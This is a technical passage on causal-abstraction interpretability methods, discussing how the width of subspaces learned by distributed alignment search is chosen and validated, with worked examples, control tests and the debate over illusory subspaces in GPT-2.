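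The size of one eighth comes from the experiments in *RAVEL*. The benchmark uses one half because token embeddings live in a higher-dimensional space, but that doesn't determine the exact size. If the options use the 26 capital letters, the differences between their averages span at most 25 dimensions, while half of Llama-3.1 8B's activation is 2,048 dimensions. The benchmark's list of settings doesn't include a reason for 16 and 32.

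The carry results are hard to interpret because DAS was run at only one size. At the best layer in Llama-3.1, DAS scored 65 out of 100 and a learned neuron mask scored 58. In Gemma-2, DAS scored 35 and the mask 43. Any set of 16 neurons spans a subspace that DAS could have chosen, so the mask can score higher only if it uses more than 16 neurons or if DAS trained badly. Runs at 64 and 256 dimensions would help to decide between these explanations. If every size scored about 35, training or the choice of site would be a more likely cause than the size.

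*MIB* tests the largest possible size by swapping the whole activation. For the answer token, this works at the final layer of the last token, where it has to, and fails at the other sites because the answer shares the activation with information about the order of the options. DAS with half the dimensions separates the answer from the order information in almost every layer.

In these sweeps, the first few dimensions can change the score a good deal, but adding more often changes it by only a few hundredths. *Whose Effect Is It?*, described earlier, also found a flat curve from 1 to 64 dimensions. Using hundreds of dimensions brings large gains mainly in *RAVEL*, whose attributes can have hundreds of values. Wider subspaces clearly score worse when the score also counts damage to other information, or when the blocks take up most of the activation.

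### One dimension for a true-or-false variable

At the other extreme, a researcher can limit each true-or-false variable to one dimension, the minimum. An experiment in *Bucketing the Good Apples* suggests why a narrow block can be useful. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a logic puzzle with three true-or-false facts, A, B and C, where the answer is true if A and B are both true or if C is true. They used DAS to look for the final answer at earlier points in the network and found a subspace with an IIA of about 0.78.

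A score like that could mean the block is too small. The researchers instead sorted the inputs into groups within which swaps nearly always succeeded. In the main group, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The subspace apparently represented C rather than the answer.

A short calculation supports this. Suppose each fact is true half the time and the swap copies only C. If the source's C is true, as in half of the pairs, the label and the network's output are both true. If the source's C is false, the label equals the source's "A and B", while the network uses the base's. Each is true a quarter of the time, so they agree in 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of cases. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.81, close to the reported score.

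A wider block might have hidden this. If the activation also held "A and B" in other directions, a block covering both parts would copy them together and score 100% for the answer, even though the network had not yet combined them. This happened with the two words in BERT.

Limiting each variable to one dimension can make a correct high-level model look wrong. In the equality networks, the high-level model was right, but one dimension per variable scored only 0.88. A researcher who stopped there might have attributed the missing 0.12 to an error in the model. Running a few larger sizes as well avoids both mistakes. If the score stays low at every size, the variable or the site is probably wrong. If it rises, the researcher can test what the added dimensions contain, as Geiger and colleagues did with their second rotation.

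### A whole curve or one point on it

A learned boundary gives one point on the curve of loss against size, and which point it gives depends partly on the penalty weight λ. With a penalty, training searches for the k that minimizes L(k) + λk/d, where L(k) is the lowest loss a block of k dimensions can reach. Measuring L(k) at several sizes therefore makes it possible to estimate roughly where the boundary would settle for any λ, without training again. The width and loss from a single learned boundary aren't enough to work out the loss at other sizes.

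The made-up example from earlier, in which a block of k dimensions of 4,096 leaves an avoidable loss of 0.5 × e^(−k/10) nats, shows how this works. Suppose a researcher sweeps four sizes and adds the penalty afterwards:

| Size | Loss left | Total, weight 10 | Total, weight 1.0 | Total, weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| 32 | 0.0204 | **0.0985** | 0.0282 | 0.0208 |
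| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.157 | **0.0165** | 0.00161 |
| 128 | 0.000001 | 0.313 | 0.0313 | **0.00156** |

The lowest totals are at 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. Three separate runs with a learned boundary would settle at 30, 53 and 83. The sweep is coarser, but unlike those runs, it also shows that going beyond 64 dimensions gains almost nothing. This analysis requires the loss at each size, and the sweeps above report only accuracies or AUCs.

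Sweeping over sizes also shows how noisy the scores are. In GPT-2 Large, the scores jump between neighbouring sizes, which suggests that differences of 0.02 mean little in that experiment. Learning the width gives no scores for other sizes, so 114 dimensions looks precise even if 20 and 300 would have scored the same.

The time a sweep takes depends mostly on the network being studied. In *RAVEL*, training a block of 128 dimensions in Llama-2 took about 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs on one GPU, while training a neuron mask, which has no rotation to learn, took 35 seconds. So roughly 70% of the time went to work that a method without a rotation also has to do. At 50 seconds per 1,000 pairs, the 30,000 pairs that *MIB* uses for the same task would take about 25 minutes for one size and 100 minutes for four, or longer in practice because large blocks are slower to train.

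Sweeping sizes by hand is practical at one site, but less so across every layer and token, where it adds to an already long search. A learned boundary suits that search better, because one run per site tries many sizes. Once the search has found a promising site, a sweep there takes little compute by comparison. Cho and colleagues similarly chose each model's best layer first, with a method that takes less compute, and swept sizes only there.

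A finished run of Wu and colleagues' method could also give a rough curve of score against width. The soft mask tends to sort the rotated directions by how much of the variable they carry, so a researcher can keep the trained rotation, cut the block to a series of smaller widths and score each one. Evaluation took 20 seconds per 1,000 pairs in *RAVEL*, and at that speed scoring twelve widths on 1,000 pairs would take four minutes. The scores at small widths would be too low, because a rotation trained for 20 dimensions can do better than the first 20 rows of one trained for 300. But if the curve is level from 300 dimensions down to 20, the other 280 were unnecessary, at least for the pairs in the test.

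## Control tests: can a subspace score well without being the one the model uses?

A learned width is informative about a network only if the network uses the subspace, and high IIA alone doesn't show that it does. DAS adjusts thousands or millions of numbers until the swaps give the right answers, and it can reach that point without finding the variable. Researchers have run several controls for this problem. Few of them tested subspace size, but their results limit what we can conclude from a learned width.

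### Random rotations and untrained networks

Wu and colleagues checked their Alpaca results by keeping the learned boundaries and replacing the trained rotation with a random one. For the high-level model with two variables, "above the lower limit" and "below the upper limit", IIA at layer 10 and token 75 fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The blocks had the same width in both cases, so the 30-point drop came from changing which directions they contained.

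The drop is weak evidence about how many of those directions matter. A random block that covers 5–10% of the activation, as Alpaca's blocks did, moves the value along any given direction only about 5–10% of the way from the base to the source. If later layers only respond to which side of the midpoint the value is on, this shift almost never flips the variable, so a narrow random block has little more effect than copying nothing. IIA would have fallen just as far if 20 of the trained directions mattered and several hundred others did not. The control also gets weaker as blocks get wider. A random block as wide as the one from the failed carry search in Olmo-3, which covered 52% of the activation, would on average move the value just past the midpoint.

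Wu and colleagues rejected two high-level models that scored about 0.60 with a random rotation. Training the rotation raised their scores to 0.70 and 0.72 at their best sites. A search can therefore raise the score by about ten points even for an algorithm that Alpaca probably does not follow.

Wu and colleagues also applied Boundless DAS to the first layer of a LLaMA-7B (the model underlying Alpaca) with random weights. This network gets almost every price-tagging question wrong. The search still found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, depending on the token, but always guessing the most common label would score 66%. The learned swaps made "yes" and "no" more likely than other words but did not distinguish between them, and they could also find swaps that favored "dog" and "give". IIA dropped to 0% on all the transfer tests that the Alpaca alignments had passed, and also when they moved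 the alignment to another LLaMA-7B with different random weights.

An untrained network could pass the rule that counts a run as a success if its width stays above zero. Such a network rarely outputs "yes" or "no" on its own, so any block that makes those words more likely lowers the loss. Training can therefore keep the width above zero even though there is no variable to find.

### Too few training pairs

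DAS can overfit even when it learns only one direction. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight language model, picks the larger of two numbers. They used DAS with k = 1 to find the direction that carries the first number. With 16 training pairs, IIA was 1.000 on those pairs and 0.688 on new ones, so they trained on 128 pairs instead.

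Wider blocks have more freedom to overfit. A block of k dimensions in an activation of d numbers has k(d − k) adjustable numbers that affect the swap. One direction in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions has 3,583 of these, or 224 per training pair with 16 pairs and 28 with 128. The 114-dimensional block that Boundless DAS learned in GPT-2 from 200 pairs had 373 per pair, and the 360-dimensional one had 734. A 300-dimensional block learned in Alpaca from 20,000 pairs would have 57.

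This count is only a rough guide, because gradient descent may not use all the available degrees of freedom, and the tests of both GPT-2 blocks used a sentence template that was absent from training. But every unnecessary dimension gives training another way to fit chance patterns in the data.

Hindupur and colleagues also retrained their direction from a second starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two directions were almost the same (cosine 0.99), and both scored 0.94 on new pairs. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, and the directions scored 0.86 and 0.80. The width was one in every run, so comparing widths would not have revealed this difference.

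With wider blocks, this comparison needs a baseline for chance. Two random blocks of widths w₁ and w₂ overlap by w₁w₂/d dimensions on average, where overlap is the sum of squared cosines between their directions. The average is 22 dimensions for two 300-dimensional blocks in Alpaca and 1,077 for two 2,100-dimensional blocks in Olmo-3. If two seeds gave 300-dimensional blocks in Alpaca that overlapped by 25, the width would be reproducible but most of the directions would not. Wu and colleagues ran three seeds for every experiment, so this comparison would take little extra computation.

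A direction that works on new pairs can still encode a different variable from the intended one. At the position of the second number, DAS found a direction that partly encoded the result of the comparison instead of the number. Copying the result also changes the answer in the required way, so IIA could be high even though the direction partly encodes the wrong variable. Hindupur and colleagues used the direction of greatest variation at that position instead.

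For prompts with three numbers, they added a test that would also help check a subspace's width. Without retraining, they swapped each direction between pairs of prompts in which the number it carries is the same, so the answer should not change. If a block had extra dimensions that carry something else, swapping it would change some of those answers.

### Copying through a silent neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can give the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It multiplies the input x by the weights 1, 0 and 1, so its three neurons hold (x, 0, x). It then adds them with weights 0, 2 and 1, which gives 0 + 0 + x = x. The third neuron carries the input to the output. The output ignores the first neuron, and the second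 is always zero but would have a strong effect if it were not.

Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The high-level model has one variable, the input, so the counterfactual label is 5. Copying the third neuron changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.

Suppose we instead swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along it, so the swap adds 4/√2 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0). The altered activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the first neuron, which the output ignores, and adds half of it to the silent second neuron, which the output layer doubles.

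These two directions are perpendicular, and each gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. Swapping both at once does not:

| Copied from the source | Altered activation | Output as x − x + x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − 1 + 1 | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 1 − 1 + 5 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 − 1 + 1 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 and third neuron | (3, 2, 5) | 5 − 1 + 5 | 9 |
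| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 5 − 5 + 1 | 1 |
| All three neurons | (5, 0, 5) | 5 − 5 + 5 | 5 |

The third column uses an observation from the reply by Wu and colleagues. In coordinates along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and the third neuron, the output is x − x + x, so the network contains three copies of the input, two of which cancel. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces only the first term, so it no longer cancels the second.

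If the block starts as the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, then grows to include the third neuron, and then all three dimensions, its IIA on pairs of different inputs goes from 100% to 0% and back to 100%. So a wider block can score lower than a narrower block inside it, even when the narrower one scores perfectly. Adding (1, −1, 2)/√6 as the second direction would be better, because it leaves the output at 5. But if the boundary moved out to include the third neuron, the loss would rise and the boundary would tend to move back.

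In this network a width of one is correct, but it does not say which direction the network uses. A swap along any unit direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) gives the right answer whenever

$$(v_1+v_3)(2v_2+v_3)=1,$$

and infinitely many directions satisfy this.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the name-position variable (whether the repeated name comes first) from the name-completion task. Each GPT-2 layer contains an MLP, which expands 768 numbers into 3,072 neurons and shrinks the result back to 768 numbers. The MLP adds these to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. Researchers had already found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task.

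They trained a one-dimensional swap on that MLP's neurons and another on the residual stream after the layer. The pairs differed only in the name position. They mainly measured what share of the log-odds in favor of the correct name the swap removes. When that share is above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Swapped part | Log-odds removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP, 3,072 dimensions | −8% | 0.0% |
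| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that the output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream, 768 dimensions | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the MLP, as in the three-neuron network, one direction has a larger effect than all 3,072 dimensions together. At least 2,304 of those dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output, because the output has only 768 numbers. Including one of these dimensions on its own in a block therefore changes nothing. But it can change the answer when it is combined in a single direction with a part that is normally constant. When Makelov and colleagues remove the dimension that has no effect on its own from that direction, most of the measured effect disappears.

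The residual-stream direction hardly depends on the ignored part, so they consider it faithful to the model. It also scores higher than the whole activation, perhaps because it was trained to have a strong effect. Hindupur and colleagues likewise treat the result of swapping the whole activation as a reference, not an upper limit. In one of their examples, copying Qwen's whole activation at the second number made the model answer 30, which combines a digit from the base's 33 with one from the source's 70.

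Swapping the whole component is a useful check that needs no training, as long as the base and source inputs differ in only one variable. If swapping one direction works but swapping the whole component does not, the direction may be acting through a normally inactive route.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an unused MLP sits between the part of the network that writes a variable to the residual stream and the part that reads it. The MLP's input contains the variable, so some direction in its neuron activations tracks the variable. Its output can point in almost any direction of the stream, so another direction in its activations could write the variable. Swapping activations along the sum of these two directions connects them, so the MLP writes the swapped value to the stream.

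Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that the three-neuron network copies its input in more than one way, and that DAS correctly found one of them. They add that several high-level descriptions of a complex network can be correct at once. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between illusory and faithful directions is artificial in the three-neuron network, because a change of coordinates makes the illusory direction the faithful one. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where the same change would have to mix an MLP with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that every unused MLP contains two copies of a variable that cancel out.

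In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticize the evidence. They regard a swap that flips 4.2% of answers as a failed search, and their own run on the same MLP gave an IIA of 4%, against 70% in the residual stream. They point out that a swap can remove much of the log-odds without changing the answer. For example, lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the log-odds. In GPT-2, however, the average odds are about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of the log-odds brings them down to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with this effect would together flip the answer.

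In another experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each pair of facts, so that the model would, for example, place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that one pair cannot show whether a direction generalizes, and that the experiment tests a trivial high-level model, which only returns the source input's answer.

Their remaining argument concerns the test that removes the ignored part of a direction. They apply it to the third neuron of the small network, the direction that everyone accepts. The part that the output uses is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the accepted direction fails the test. But this vector is shorter than one unit, which shrinks the swap. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would widen the gap, yet a swap along the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives exactly 5. The used part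 of (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after rescaling, because the output layer has only one row of weights and the used part of every direction points the same way. So they are right that the test cannot separate the two directions in this network, but this is weak evidence about GPT-2, where the output weights have 768 rows.

The two sides later moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who led the work on DAS and co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. It adds that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small data set, which is close to the objection about single facts. It keeps the claim that DAS can create a variable instead of finding one, and reports an even stronger direction in the MLP after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. It recommends running such searches in the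 residual stream, because no connection skips past it, and checking more than the final answer.

Boundless DAS learned its two widths in GPT-2 from the output of the attention heads, which the residual stream bypasses. The swaps in Alpaca act on the residual stream at one token, which is safer, although later layers can still read the other tokens. As a further check, Hindupur and colleagues swapped the plane that holds both numbers while freezing 12 MLP neurons that seem to do the comparison. IIA fell sharply, so the swap works largely through neurons that respond to the numbers in ordinary processing.

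### Swaps into states that no input produces

No input to the three-neuron network can produce the altered activation (3, 2, 1), because the second neuron is zero on every input. Grant and colleagues call such states divergent and treat the findings of Makelov and colleagues as one case of a wider problem.

Divergence does not by itself identify a bad subspace. Copying only the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces because the first and third neurons always agree. That state is 2.8 units from the nearest natural state, compared with 2.4 units for (3, 2, 1).

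A swap is certain to stay among natural states only if every value inside the block can occur with every value outside it. Grant and colleagues prove a related result, that a box aligned with the axes is the only convex set of states in which swapping any set of neurons always gives another state in the set. At zero width the altered activation is the base's, and at full width it is the source's, so neither diverges from natural states. At any width in between, divergence is possible, even if the width is correct.

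To measure divergence in practice, they ran the Boundless DAS tutorial on price tagging and compared 1,000 altered activations with natural ones. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the average distance points in one cloud must move to match another. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other, even though behavioral accuracy was high.

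Whether unnatural activations are a problem depends on the claim being made. In one of their examples, a small network has a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. They add the average difference between two classes, A and B, to an activation from class B. In one of two cases, the answer changes to A only because the inactive neuron becomes active. When they raise a separate context signal, the same altered activation gives a third answer, C, at a signal strength where no natural input would. An intervention can therefore pass every test on one set of prompts and fail on another. Wide blocks may be at greater risk, because each additional dimension that varies with something outside the block is another possible source of unnatural combinations.

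Their remedy adds a term to the training loss that pulls the altered activation ĥ toward a natural target:

$$L = L_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac12\lVert\hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

The target h_CL is the average of natural activations in which the high-level variables have the values the swap should produce. Because price tagging uses continuous amounts, few existing prompts matched exactly, so the researchers generated a suitable prompt for each pair. With a small weight ε, the distance to natural activations fell and IIA stayed the same.

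They tested a version without the behavioral loss on artificial activations with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. It reduced the distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA was 0.997 with the ordinary loss and 0.999 with the new one. It also did better on classes that were absent from training. Across 30 runs, IIA on unfamiliar classes tended to be lower when the distance in training was larger, and distance explained 73% of the variation. But the runs used three losses, so other differences between the losses may account for part of this relationship.

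Adding this term to Boundless DAS could change what the width measures. In the three-neuron network, the target is (5, 0, 5), and the only one-dimensional swap that reaches it is along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The term would therefore single out this direction from infinitely many, even though it includes the first neuron, which the output ignores. For a variable with many values, the block would need to include every dimension in which the average activations differ, even those that no later layer uses. Grant and colleagues' modified version compares only the parts inside the learned blocks, which should reduce the pressure to include unused dimensions.

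### Maps more flexible than a rotation

Every width so far assumes that the search uses a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) also allows nonlinear maps. As Grant and colleagues summarize the result, a powerful enough map can align any high-level model with a neural network, under certain assumptions.

The two-neuron network from the first worked example shows how this can happen. Its rotated activation is the pair of inputs, and the network answers "true" if 1.28 x₁ + 0.60 x₂ is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A different algorithm could first compute whether the two inputs are equal, then answer "true" if they are and the first input is 1. That algorithm gives the right answer on all four input pairs, but no step in the network computes equality.

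For a swap of the equality variable, the label is "true" if the source's inputs are equal and the base's first input is true. A rotation cannot match this. Across all directions and sizes, the best swap gets 14 of the 16 pairs right, an IIA of 87.5%, and copying nothing or everything gets 12. A map that bends the plane can send the four activations to any four points, so let it send them here:

| Inputs | New coordinate 1: inputs equal | New coordinate 2: first input |
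|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 0), copying coordinate 1 changes the base's mapped activation from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Undoing the map gives the activation for the inputs (1, 1), and the network outputs "true", as the label requires. All 16 pairs succeed in the same way, with a width of one. Every altered activation is also a natural one, so a check for divergence would not detect a problem. The map itself must compute equality to put the four activations in their new places.

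A rotation cannot do this kind of computation for the network, so a high score with a rotation is better evidence. But the measured width depends on the kind of map. For example, the odd-or-even variable needs all n dimensions under a rotation but only one under a nonlinear map. A large width under a rotation can therefore mean that the network uses a curved or combined code, and a small width under a nonlinear map can mean that the map did the computation. Widths are comparable only between searches that use the same kind of map.

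A variable encoded along a curve does not always need more than one linear dimension. Hindupur and colleagues found that the activations for two-digit numbers in layer 13 of Qwen lie along a curve, but the single direction they learned there reached an IIA of 0.94 on new pairs. One direction is enough for a comparison because position along it rises with the number.
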